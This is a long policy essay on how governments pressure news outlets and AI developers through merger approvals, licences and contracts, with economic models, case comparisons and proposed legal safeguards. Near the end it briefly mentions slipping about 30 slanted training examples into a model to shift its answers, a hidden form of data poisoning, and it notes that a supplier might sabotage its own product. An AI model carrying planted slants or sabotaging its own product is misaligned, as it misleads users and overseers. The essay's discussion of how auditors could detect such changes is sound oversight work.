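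Timing alone can't separate these explanations, because elections change what users want as well as who runs the government. A better study would record models' answers to several hundred questions every week, including models from developers that sell to US agencies and from some that don't. If only the federal suppliers' models changed their answers after a new purchasing rule, and mainly on subjects officials had complained about, anticipatory compliance would be much more likely. Researchers should also test each model with and without its system prompt. A change that appears only with the prompt could be a quick response to a complaint, while one that remains without it probably came from training that began months earlier.

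The most direct evidence would be in developers' internal records, which include the guidelines they give to the people and models that grade answers, and earlier drafts of their model specifications. If a guideline on describing the president changed the week after a call from the White House, and an employee wrote in an email that the call was the reason, outsiders would not have to infer the cause from questionnaire scores.

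## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Outsiders can rarely tell why a developer changed its AI model. They can more easily work out when pressure would be worthwhile, because officials and companies both weigh what they would gain from a deal against what they would lose. Economists have analysed this trade-off for newspapers and television, and their economic model explains the broadcasters' behaviour better than the AI developers'.

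### A model of media capture

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a government that has done something wrong. Several news outlets have proof, and the government can offer each one a favour to keep quiet, either cash or a decision that helps another of its owner's businesses. If even one outlet publishes, every voter finds out and the government loses the next election.

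The outcome depends on four quantities:

- n, the number of outlets
- a, the audience revenue an outlet would earn if it alone published the story
- τ, the cost to the government of giving an outlet a favour worth one dollar
- r, the value to the government of staying in power

The government pays to silence every outlet if the total bill, nτa, is less than r. Otherwise it pays nobody and the story comes out.

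Each outlet must receive the full a, the value of an exclusive, to keep quiet. If five outlets all published, each would earn only a fifth of a. But once the other four have agreed to keep quiet, the fifth could earn all of a by publishing alone, so it will refuse anything less. Each additional outlet therefore adds τa to the total bill.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in power is worth $300 million to the government, an exclusive is worth $20 million to an outlet, and each dollar of favours costs the government $2. Silencing one outlet then costs the government $40 million, so it would silence five for $200 million but not eight for $320 million. If the exclusive were worth $35 million, even five outlets would be too expensive, at $350 million.

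Real bribes have followed something like this pattern. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief under Alberto Fujimori, kept careful records of his bribes, and Besley and Prat note that he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. They also compared 88 countries and found that leaders had been in office an average of 12.4 years where the state owned much of the newspaper market, against 5.2 years elsewhere. They warn that this comparison is crude and doesn't show what caused the difference.

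### Why an approval is a cheap favour

A discretionary approval can cost an official far less than $2 for each dollar it is worth to the company. If a delayed merger costs the buyer $33 million a month in interest, an official can save the company that sum by deciding a month sooner, at no cost to the public budget. If the official would pay $1 million to avoid the criticism that follows, τ is about 0.03, and silencing an outlet whose exclusive is worth $20 million costs roughly $600,000. If every outlet had a merger pending, the government in the example could afford to silence nearly 500 of them.

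Approval is easiest to grant as a favour when the merger is harmless, because the official gives up nothing by granting it. The economist Diana Moss told Columbia Journalism Review that Omnicom's purchase of Interpublic raised no significant competition concerns, and described the term on political viewpoints as what the companies had to accept to get the deal. If that is right, the FTC obtained the term in exchange for an approval it had little reason to withhold. Approval may also require little formal process. The FCC approved Nexstar's purchase of Tegna without a vote of the commissioners, according to American Economic Liberties Project's *Courts Must Grant California’s Emergency Motion to Prevent Illegal Nexstar-Tegna Broadcast TV*.

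Besley and Prat's model includes favours but no threats. An official who holds up an approval that the company would otherwise have received can offer to grant it in return for compliance, so the official gives up almost nothing if the threat works. A threat that fails is worse for the official, who must back down or carry it out. Carrying it out may lead to a lawsuit, as the FCC's early review of ABC's licences did.

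The model also has only one round, but in practice an official who has obtained one concession can ask for another. Poynter reported that soon after Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit, Trump wrote that the networks' licences "could, and should, be revoked" and named ABC, which had settled with him seven months earlier. A company deciding whether to yield should therefore value the favour at less than it appears to be worth.

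Besley and Prat expect an outlet to be easier to influence if its owner has other businesses that government can help, and hardest to influence if it has many shareholders and none in control. The carmaker FIAT, for instance, controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers until 2003 and stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports. Paramount fits this prediction because it had a controlling shareholder who wanted to sell, and the Daily Herald described the settlement with Trump as a way to protect that shareholder's business interests. Disney has no controlling shareholder, yet it also settled and took Kimmel off the air, so dispersed ownership is at best a partial defence.

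### Where the model fits AI developers badly

In the model, one outlet that publishes a story informs everybody, whereas a chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked. If ChatGPT stopped discussing a scandal, a frank answer from Claude would not inform ChatGPT's users, so an official could gain a lot by changing a single popular chatbot.

Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020), in *The Price of Silence*, changed the model in a way that brings it closer to this situation. In their version, some voters never hear a story that only a few outlets carry, so the government can leave those outlets free. A silenced outlet that published the story would have to share its audience with the free ones, so it accepts a smaller favour to stay silent. If profits also rise more than proportionately with audience, the saving on each outlet outweighs the cost of paying more of them, and a very competitive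 market becomes easier to capture than a moderately competitive one. If profits rise only in proportion to audience, Besley and Prat's original conclusion holds. Nobody has published the figures that would show which version describes chatbots.

The audience revenue from dissent, a, is probably small for an AI developer. A newspaper sells more copies when it exposes a minister, but most people and companies pay for a chatbot to write code or draft documents, and few would cancel because it had become evasive about the president. When a is small, a government has to offer less to secure the developer's silence. However, the developer's employees might object, as might business customers who wonder what else the model is evasive about.

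News outlets in the model can hide a true story but can't invent one. A chatbot's ranking of presidents, however, is an opinion, and an official may want it changed as much as suppressed. Other demands have little to do with elections. The Pentagon wanted a tool without the supplier's restrictions, and the Commerce Department wanted a security hole closed. The model can help explain why a company agreed to such a demand, but not whether the demand was justified.

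### Evidence from Argentina and Hungary

Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, compared monthly front-page coverage of government corruption scandals in Argentina's four main newspapers with government spending on advertising in each paper from 1998 to 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each front page went to scandals involving the government then in office, and found 101 scandals on 970 front pages.

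When government advertising in a newspaper rose by one standard deviation (0.26 million pesos at 2000 values), its coverage of scandals fell by 0.23 of a front page that month, or 18 per cent of a standard deviation. The estimate compares months within the same newspaper and presidency, so governments' preference for sympathetic newspapers does not fully explain it. Without this restriction, the estimate was more than twice as large, which suggests that political sympathy explains much of the raw pattern. Also allowing for trends over each presidency reduced the estimate further and left it only weakly significant. Advertising had no such relationship with coverage of scandals outside government.

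The researchers call the result a correlation. It could also arise because a government prefers not to advertise next to corruption stories, or because a scandal sells so many papers that private ads crowd out the government's. Size seems to have helped papers resist pressure, since Nieman Lab notes that coverage in the two larger papers was less sensitive to government advertising than in the two smaller ones.

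Research on Hungary comes closer to showing cause, because some media owners there gained or lost close ties to the government quite suddenly. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) compared where state-owned companies advertised with where private companies did. Lajos Simicska, a former roommate of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, owned the main right-wing daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, and in 2011 his business group also acquired *Metropol*, a free tabloid handed out in underground stations. Within a month, state-owned companies raised *Metropol*'s share of their newspaper advertising from 20 to 50 per cent, while its share of private companies' newspaper advertising stayed low. A change in readership can't explain the increase, because *Metropol*'s readers can't have changed that quickly.

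After Simicska and Orbán fell out in February 2015, state-owned companies cut the two papers' share of their newspaper advertising from 60 to 20 per cent. The share of *Magyar Nemzet* articles mentioning a corruption scandal rose by 1.25 percentage points compared with a right-wing daily that Simicska didn't own, a large change given that the other daily averaged about 1.3 per cent. The reverse happened at Origo, a leading news site, after a business group linked to an ally of Orbán bought it in 2016. State advertising moved to Origo, and its corruption coverage fell by 1.65 percentage points compared with its main rival's.

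An owner who has quarrelled with the prime minister may also want to attack him without getting anything in return. The published version, *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021), uses a structural model to separate the exchange of favours from the owner's ideology and finds that both were important. It also finds that government advertising makes owning news outlets more profitable for the government's friends, and so affects who owns them. CBS resembles this case, since its lasting changes came with a new owner.

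The 2017 version also estimated τ for Hungarian advertising at about 1.9, meaning that the government spent about $1.90 for each dollar of benefit to a friendly outlet. Approving a merger quickly costs a government much less for the same benefit.

### Pending licences and mergers

A company waiting for a merger or licence needs one decision, whereas advertising money comes in every month. The closest evidence on such decisions comes from Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government refused to renew the licence of the opposition channel RCTV in 2007. *Static in Venezuela*, a report by the Committee to Protect Journalists, states that dozens of other stations had licences up for renewal and that some outlets pulled back on critical programming. This is anticipatory compliance, though the report did not measure how much coverage changed.

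Knight and Tribin (2022), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, found that after the government closed RCTV, support for Chávez fell in places that could receive another opposition channel, Globovisión, relative to places that could not. This supports Besley and Prat's view that one remaining outlet can defeat an attempt to silence the media.

Srinivasan (2019) reports that American antitrust agencies reviewing mergers favour companies based in the districts of powerful members of Congress who oversee the agencies. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) found that owners influence which stories their outlets cover, and ranked Sinclair's outlets the least independent of those held by 61 owners. Neither study measures coverage while a merger is pending, and no published study appears to have done so.

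### The cases side by side

| Case | Benefit at stake | Official's discretion | Written demand? | Subject | What the company did | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paramount and Skydance, 2025 | Consent to an $8 billion merger | Broad public-interest test | None published; Skydance's promises were in writing | Viewpoint | Promised an ombudsman and a range of viewpoints | No ruling |
| Kimmel's suspension, 2025 | Consent to Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase; ABC's licences | Broad over the purchase, narrower over licences | No; podcast remarks | Viewpoint | Dropped the show, then restored it | No ruling on the suspension |
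| ABC's licences, 2026 | Eight station licences | Limited by hearings and appeals | Yes, but the order cited discrimination | Viewpoint, according to ABC | Sued | Blocked the review as probable retaliation |
| Omnicom, 2025 | Consent to a $13.5 billion merger | Wide in settling, narrower in court | Yes | Political grounds for placing advertising | Accepted | No ruling on the order |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Two states' agreement not to object | Wide, under charity law | Yes | Safety and security | Revised its plan | No ruling |
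| GSA's AI clause, 2026 | Federal sales | Wide; the buyer sets the terms | Yes | Viewpoint and use in drafts; mainly accuracy in the final text | Suppliers objected together | No ruling |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Agreement worth up to $200 million | Wide over purchases, narrower over designations | Yes | Use | Refused and sued | One court found retaliation; another upheld a designation |
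| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Permission to serve foreign users | Wide; a letter to one company | Yes | Security | Withdrew both models, then added a filter | No known ruling |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Officials' agreement to a public release | Undefined; no licensing law | None published | Security | Delayed the public release | No ruling |
| Chinese chatbots | Clearance to launch | Wide, with published tests | Yes | Viewpoint, security and other harms | Trained in refusals and added filters | Courts don't strike down the rules |
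| Gemini in India, 2024 | Nothing pending | Wide influence over Google's other services | Yes, after a public accusation | Viewpoint | Said it had fixed the problem within a day | No ruling |
| Missouri's letters, 2025 | Nothing pending | Can investigate, but needs a court to enforce | Yes | Viewpoint | No public change | No ruling |

American courts have ruled only in cases where a company refused and sued, so the rulings are a poor guide to the deals that companies accepted. The table also includes only cases that became public, so it would omit any developer that privately changed an answer, or refused to, after a telephone call.

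### Deadlines and dependence

Companies awaiting approval for a large deal usually gave in. Paramount, Skydance and Omnicom all accepted terms about content or political judgement that they would otherwise have had little reason to accept.

Anthropic is an exception, because it refused the Pentagon despite a deadline, probably because most of its customers were outside defence. So the size of the deal relative to the rest of the business is what counts. Anthropic did comply at once with the Commerce Department's letter, which affected its newest products everywhere. But the department had also threatened criminal penalties, and its letter concerned a security flaw, whereas the Pentagon had asked for something Anthropic considered a matter of conscience. One therefore can't tell from these two episodes how much dependence mattered by itself.

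Google doesn't fit either, since it had no approval pending when it dealt with the complaint about Gemini's answer on Modi.

Companies that depend on a single agency also tend to yield to it. When Nexstar and Sinclair dropped Kimmel, Bloomberg Law's *FCC's Carr Holds Sway Over Local TV Stations Eager to Merge* (2025) pointed out that station owners needed the FCC to approve their mergers and to make the rule changes they wanted. But Nexstar put the show back while it still needed the FCC's consent, and ABC sued the FCC, which licenses its stations. ABC was better able to withstand a long case because it already held its licences.

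### Rivals who accept

In Besley and Prat's model, having more newspapers protects the press, because a newspaper that reports what its rivals have kept quiet about gains readers. Having more capable suppliers has the opposite effect in procurement. If one supplier refuses a contract term, the government can still get what it wants by giving the contract to a rival that accepts, so each supplier's refusal becomes weaker as the number of rivals grows.

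OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, as the philosopher Michael Gregory writes in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*. Gregory calls the developers' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by giving in, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both refused.

In a hypothetical example, two developers could share a $200 million contract, and each values its limits on military use at $60 million. If both keep their limits, the government has to accept them, and each developer earns $100 million. If both drop them, each still earns $100 million but loses limits it values at $60 million, for a net gain of $40 million. If only one drops them, it wins the whole contract, for a net gain of $140 million, and the other gets nothing. Each developer does better by dropping its limits whatever the other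 does, so both drop them and gain $40 million each instead of $100 million.

This version needs a small change to account for Anthropic's refusal. Suppose a developer that refuses alone wins $50 million of business from people who admire its stand. Once its rival has accepted, refusing is worth $50 million and accepting only $40 million. If its rival refuses, it still does better by accepting. In the stable result, one developer accepts and the other refuses, which is roughly what happened. The example leaves out the supply-chain designation, which made the penalty for refusing much larger than a lost contract.

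Refusing may not achieve a company's purpose, even if the company earns back the money it loses. Anthropic kept its model out of uses it objected to, but once the Pentagon switched to other suppliers, the law and the terms Anthropic's rivals had accepted determined whether the military could pursue those uses.

The response to GSA's clause shows that competitors don't always undercut each other. Suppliers objected together to the drafts before any of them had to choose between signing and walking away, so each company risked little by objecting. The Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic separately, when other suppliers were already available.

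The effect of rivals is less clear for answers the public sees. If every other chatbot became evasive about a president, the one that still answered plainly might attract users, much as a newspaper with an exclusive does. But users would have to notice the difference and care enough to switch.

### Customers who object

Disney's customers cancelled subscriptions over Kimmel's suspension, and his show returned within a week. CBS's evening news lost viewers in the first quarter of 2026, according to ratings cited by Media Matters, a critic of the network's new management. By contrast with Disney, CBS's owner kept both the editor and the policy. Losing an audience may not change the mind of an owner who already wanted the new direction.

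Viewers may also have had less to object to than critics suggest. AllSides' *Has CBS News' Bias Moved Right Under Bari Weiss' Leadership?* (2026) still rated the network "Lean Left" after an expert panel and a survey of hundreds of Americans. A rating with so few categories could miss a shift, and AllSides conducted the reviews only two to three months after Weiss arrived.

Customers can also pressure a company to yield, and some of Anthropic's business clients had doubts about the company during the dispute. Di Tella and Franceschelli describe a similar case in Argentina, where the government refused to advertise in *Noticias*, a magazine critical of it. After the magazine sued, its editor said private advertising had fallen by half, even though circulation was growing steadily.

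## Safeguards for developers' choices about model behaviour

Customers helped bring Kimmel back to ABC but could not undo the changes at CBS, so a developer can't rely on customers for protection. Most proposals for stronger protection involve lawsuits, new statutes or rules that developers adopt for themselves. The legal proposals work best when there is evidence that an official made a demand, and it is much harder to deal with developers complying before anyone asks.

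### Suing officials over coercion

Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group where people in the Chicago area reported sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of the agents. Facebook removed the group and Apple removed the app after pressure from two members of Trump's cabinet, Pam Bondi and Kristi Noem. In April 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that Rosado and Kreisau would probably win their First Amendment case.

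Plaintiffs in these cases usually struggle to prove that the government caused the removal. Eric Goldman's blog post *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026) lists three facts that persuaded Alonso: both companies had already reviewed and accepted the material, they changed their minds immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials then publicly took credit. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had no comparable evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court saw no specific findings about what had caused any particular removal, and noted that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts.

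A chatbot user would need similar evidence, such as saved copies of the old answer and a dated message from an official. But few users save answers, and officials rarely boast about getting them changed. Goldman wonders whether the case would have ended differently if Bondi and Noem had simply thanked the companies for their help.

Judge Alonso's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, forbids the defendants from taking any "formal or informal" action to pressure Facebook into suppressing Rosado's group. ABC asked for similar wording against the FCC but did not get it, because it had not specified which future threats it meant. A developer would therefore do better to ask a court to protect a particular answer or policy. But Alonso couldn't make Facebook or Apple restore what they had removed, and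 a user who won a case over a chatbot's answer might not get the old answer back. In August, Alonso refused to dismiss the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* lists as ongoing.

Plaintiffs can also settle. In March 2026 the Trump administration signed a consent decree with the plaintiffs who had lost *Murthy*, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The decree bars the surgeon general and two federal agencies, for ten years, from threatening five social media platforms to make them remove protected speech. Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) notes that it covers only the plaintiffs, so it does not protect AI developers. An administration is also less likely to sign such a decree about its own conduct than about its predecessor's, which this one was glad to condemn.

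### A federal ban on jawboning

In June 2026, U.S. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (2026). It would bar federal agencies and officials from coercing a broadcaster, an online platform or an AI provider into a "content action". For AI, this includes adding, altering or removing information that the system generates.

People harmed by federal coercion could sue for damages for the first time. Calvert (2026) points out in *The JAWBONE Act* that they could do so even if the pressure failed. If the government argued that a plaintiff lacked standing, the judge could allow 30 days of evidence-gathering and extend it once by up to 30 more. This would help a chatbot user more than it would have helped the *Murthy* plaintiffs, who had already obtained thousands of pages of emails.

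The bill would have helped Kimmel most, because he could probably have sued over Carr's podcast remarks himself, without waiting for ABC to decide whether to fight its regulator. It would not have applied to Missouri's letters about presidential rankings, because it covers only federal officials.

The bill defines coercion as taking, threatening or hinting at an unfavourable action and doesn't mention rewards, which leaves a gap for leverage through approvals. An official who sped up a merger approval in return for friendlier news coverage could say that he had only offered a favour. Under *Vullo* that can still be coercion, and the bill could easily state this too. The bill also covers only expression that the First Amendment protects, so a court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's answer qualifies.

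The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18–10 on 16 September, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove the bill's references to communications with AI providers, but it lost 15–13. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. The bill exempts the enforcement of federal law, but there is no federal AI standard to enforce, so Cantwell fears that the company could sue the employee.

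Cruz disagrees with her reading, though he promised to keep working on how the bill applies to AI. A request with no hint of a penalty wouldn't be coercion under the bill, so her example is weaker than it sounds. But courts would also consider whether the employee's agency regulates the company, and a cautious employee might decide not to call. Congress could solve most of this problem by exempting requests about a short list of dangerous capabilities.

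The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) urged the full Senate to pass the bill quickly. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Public logs of officials' requests

The same bill would require agencies to report their communications with these companies about what the companies publish or generate. Agencies would send records to a central office at least every 120 days. A public website would summarise each communication and identify any request for a content action, whether stated or implied. Companies could file complaints through the website, and these would go to the agency's inspector general and to Congress.

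A log like this might have included the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, although officials could argue that the request concerned a product's release and not expression. The limit lasted only about two weeks, so the entry could have appeared months after it ended. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would probably have been exempt as enforcement of federal law. The bill also exempts classified information.

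The system covers phone calls, but it relies partly on employees to report their own, and officials who know a demand is improper are the least likely to record it. A second log kept by the companies would help reveal omissions. If OpenAI listed a call that the White House had left out, journalists and inspectors would know which call to investigate.

### Bans on viewpoint conditions in mergers

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the *Broadcast Freedom and Independence Act of 2025* four months before the FCC approved the Skydance merger. The bill would bar the FCC from punishing broadcasters for their views or attaching any condition about viewpoints to its approval of a deal. The FCC could still act against fraud, obscenity and incitement. Representative Doris Matsui is the lead sponsor of a House version, according to AEI, a conservative think tank. Modern Action,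 a site that explains legislation, lists Luján's bill as still in committee.

Had it been law, Luján's bill would have given ABC another argument against the early review of its licences. It might not have blocked Skydance's promises, which the FCC treated as voluntary. To block such promises, the ban would have to cover any promise that an agency relies on when it gives consent. It would also have to apply to other agencies, since the bill would not affect the FTC or the Commerce Department.

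A free-market think tank has proposed a different rule, under which the FCC could impose only conditions specific to the deal (Cole (2025), in *Congress Urged To Make FCC Merger OKs Deal-Specific*). Skydance's ombudsman for complaints of bias would fail that test, because the merger did not create the alleged bias. The NBC ombudsman of 2011 would probably pass, since Comcast's purchase created the risk that a new owner would interfere with journalists. The two rules would work better together. The deal-specific rule deals better with promises that avoid the word "viewpoint", but it is weaker against the Omnicom order, because the FTC argued that the merger itself made a boycott more likely.

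### Procedural limits on licensing

If Congress gives officials power to block AI models, *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, offers a way to limit that power. An exhibitor was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. Although the state conceded that it would have licensed the film, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the procedure made it too easy for censors to suppress lawful films by delay.

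The Court required the censor to prove that a film is unprotected. The censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, and the court must then decide promptly. Under other rulings, a licensing law must also set definite standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the message. The Court has relaxed some of these requirements for licences that don't involve judging content, such as permits for adult bookshops.

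Vagle's October 2026 proposal to build such protections into licensing is attractive because developers wouldn't first have to prove that model weights are speech, which they might well fail to do. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein points out that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. If courts agree, they may not impose the *Freedman* rules on weights, in which case only Congress could.

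A statute could list the dangerous abilities that justify blocking a model, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The Commerce Department could suspend a model at once, but within seven days it would have to lift the suspension or ask a judge to extend it. The judge would then have 14 days to rule, and the department would have to prove the danger.

Under these hypothetical deadlines, Anthropic might have waited up to 21 days for a ruling on Fable 5, whereas Lutnick lifted the real controls after 18 days. The procedure might not have brought the model back sooner, but Lutnick would have had to explain why he had restricted Fable 5 when rival models could find the same flaws. He also couldn't have kept an open-ended right to reimpose the controls.

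Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, especially when the evidence is classified, and a developer losing sales every day may prefer to settle in the first week. Open models are a harder case because nobody can recall the downloaded copies after a mistaken release. The government would therefore have a good argument for reviewing them before release and for longer than seven days, but the statute should still limit how long the review can take.

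Congress could put such rules in several bills. Besides the three already proposed, Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### Buying AI without controlling its opinions

An agency buying a chatbot to answer pension questions can test the competing products on several hundred real questions whose answers its staff already know. A model that lectures people instead of answering them would score badly, and nobody would need to measure its ideology. The agency could publish the questions after each competition so that losing suppliers could check the marking, and write new ones for the next so that developers couldn't train for the test. Such tests work less well for tasks with no agreed answer, such as summarising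 public comments on an immigration rule, where the graders' own politics may affect the scores.

State governments could start by writing better contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and classified 77 per cent of their provisions as boilerplate and only 5.3 per cent as dealing with transparency. It recommends standard clauses, closer review of riskier uses, and a fact sheet from every supplier. These proposals are meant to protect the public, but standard terms would also make it harder for an official to add a political one. But states often adopt contracts that another state has negotiated, so one bad clause could spread widely.

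Contracts should also say that their terms on model behaviour apply only to the version the government uses. The JAWBONE Act similarly exempts instructions about an agency's own official use of an AI system. With this limit, GSA's June draft could still have restricted the system prompt for federal staff, but not the selection of training data for a model that the public also uses. Developers would sometimes have to pay for a separate version.

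Penalties for refusing a contract term should be limited to that contract. This limit would have changed Anthropic's case more than any other proposal here. The Pentagon could still have dropped Claude, but the refused term would not have justified telling the Treasury to stop using it or forbidding military contractors to deal with the company. EFF argues that the Pentagon wanted to punish an uncooperative company, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion it reviewed to the refused term. Under this limit, a court could strike down the wider bans without deciding which account of the motive was right.

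The government would still need an exception for when it has evidence that a supplier might sabotage its own product, and the exception would have to give the supplier notice and a chance to reply. Even with such a rule, an agency could quietly choose a different supplier for its next contract.

### What developers can do themselves

Developers can publish their model specifications and system prompts with a record of every change. A useful entry would give the date, the old and new wording, the reason, and whether an official had asked for the change. Google said it had fixed Gemini's answer about Modi but never said how, and such a record would have shown whether it added a filter or rewrote an instruction. The specification and the system prompt both need to be public. Özden (2026) explains in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* that Claude's constitution sets broad priorities,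 while the system prompt adds more specific directions. A company could still change a model's behaviour without editing either document, by changing the private guidelines for grading answers during training.

Internet companies such as Google already publish figures on government requests to remove content. AI developers could do the same for requests to change a model, although a count would not be very informative, since one demand about the president may matter more than 500 about fraud. They should publish each request and their response to it, unless the law forbids it. Announcing this policy before any request arrives would help, because officials would expect publicity and the company would look less defiant for following it. The companies most afraid of an official would still be the most tempted to leave something out.

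Outside assessors could check whether these disclosures are complete by comparing the published system prompt with the one in use, reading the grading guidelines, and running the model with and without its prompt. Hidden training examples are harder to find. In the Taiwan experiment, 30 slanted answers were enough to change the model. If a developer hid that many among a million others, an assessor who read 1,000 at random would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of them, although 30 might not be enough to change a model trained on so much other material. Assessors should therefore search by subject, starting with whatever officials have complained about. They also need a contract that lets them publish their findings, so that the developer cannot suppress them.

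A developer could also slow down politically sensitive changes. It might require two senior people from different departments to approve any change that an official has requested, and then wait 14 days before making it, with an exception for security flaws. Staff would have time to object, and the company could truthfully tell the official that it can't act today. However, real mistakes would last longer. If Gemini did treat Modi less fairly than other leaders, a two-week wait would have left the unfair answer in place just before an election.

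These internal rules work only if the owner is willing to follow them. xAI's promise to review changes to Grok's prompt did not prevent the "MechaHitler" episode less than two months later.

### Safety rules and unelected developers

Legal protection for developers against officials could also block rules that most people would want. xAI has already used the First Amendment to challenge AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, first published by Lawfare) treats the challenge as an early test case. It reports that a judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. If xAI wins, legislatures may struggle to require the change records and request logs that would expose political pressure.

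Salib would avoid this problem by giving AI output weaker protection. On this view, a chatbot's answer is not a communication from a protected speaker, so the law should treat it more like a tool for speech, such as a loudspeaker. That would give the government more room to set safety rules, but it would also give officials more room to seek kinder answers about the president, unless courts kept a strict rule against viewpoint conditions. Another Lawfare article advises lawmakers to pay closer attention to exactly what they are regulating, or risk losing in court.

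Part of the objection is that nobody elected the people who write Claude's constitution or Grok's system prompt. An elected government has a better claim than a company to settle public questions, but that claim supports laws that legislators debate and pass openly much more than it supports a private request from an official who is holding up a merger. Voters also judge the government partly on what chatbots tell them, so officials who control those answers can weaken the elections that give them their authority.

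But that reply doesn't justify the developers' own power. The best-documented political changes to any American model came from Grok's owner, and a ban on jawboning would not have prevented them. Disclosure and outside assessment would apply to both owners and officials, so Congress has good reason to prioritise these measures over broad new immunities.

### Separating security requirements from viewpoint conditions

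Each of these safeguards needs a way to distinguish security requirements from viewpoint conditions. A workable distinction would depend on how the harm happens. A security requirement limits a model's help with a specified harmful act, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, while a viewpoint condition depends on what an answer might lead people to believe about a person, party or policy. An assessor can apply a security requirement without deciding whose opinion is right. The requirement should also cover every model with the same ability, because officials can use even a neutral rule to punish one company.

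Suppose measles is spreading and a health official tells developers that their next models will be approved only if their chatbots stop saying the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease. The claim is false and could kill children, but it does harm through what parents believe, so under this distinction the demand is a viewpoint condition. The official could publish the evidence and urge developers to use it, but could not make approval depend on their doing so. A rule against recommending a toxic dose of vitamin A as a treatment would be acceptable, because an assessor can check the dose.

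This result is harmful because some parents would believe the false answer. But an exception for false statements would let officials decide which statements are false. A later health official who distrusted vaccines could use that power to make every chatbot warn parents against them.

Suppose a homeland security official demands that a chatbot refuse to help build an app that maps sightings of immigration agents, because someone might use it to attack them. Although this demand concerns an act and a physical danger, it singles out one group of officers. The chatbot would presumably still help with an app that maps police speed traps, and many of the people who want to track immigration agents oppose what the agents do. A rule against helping anyone find a public employee's home address would be acceptable, because it protects every employee from the same danger. To justify a rule about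 immigration agents alone, the official should have to show that such apps put them in a danger that other officers don't face. Proof that attackers had already used one to ambush agents would be strong evidence.
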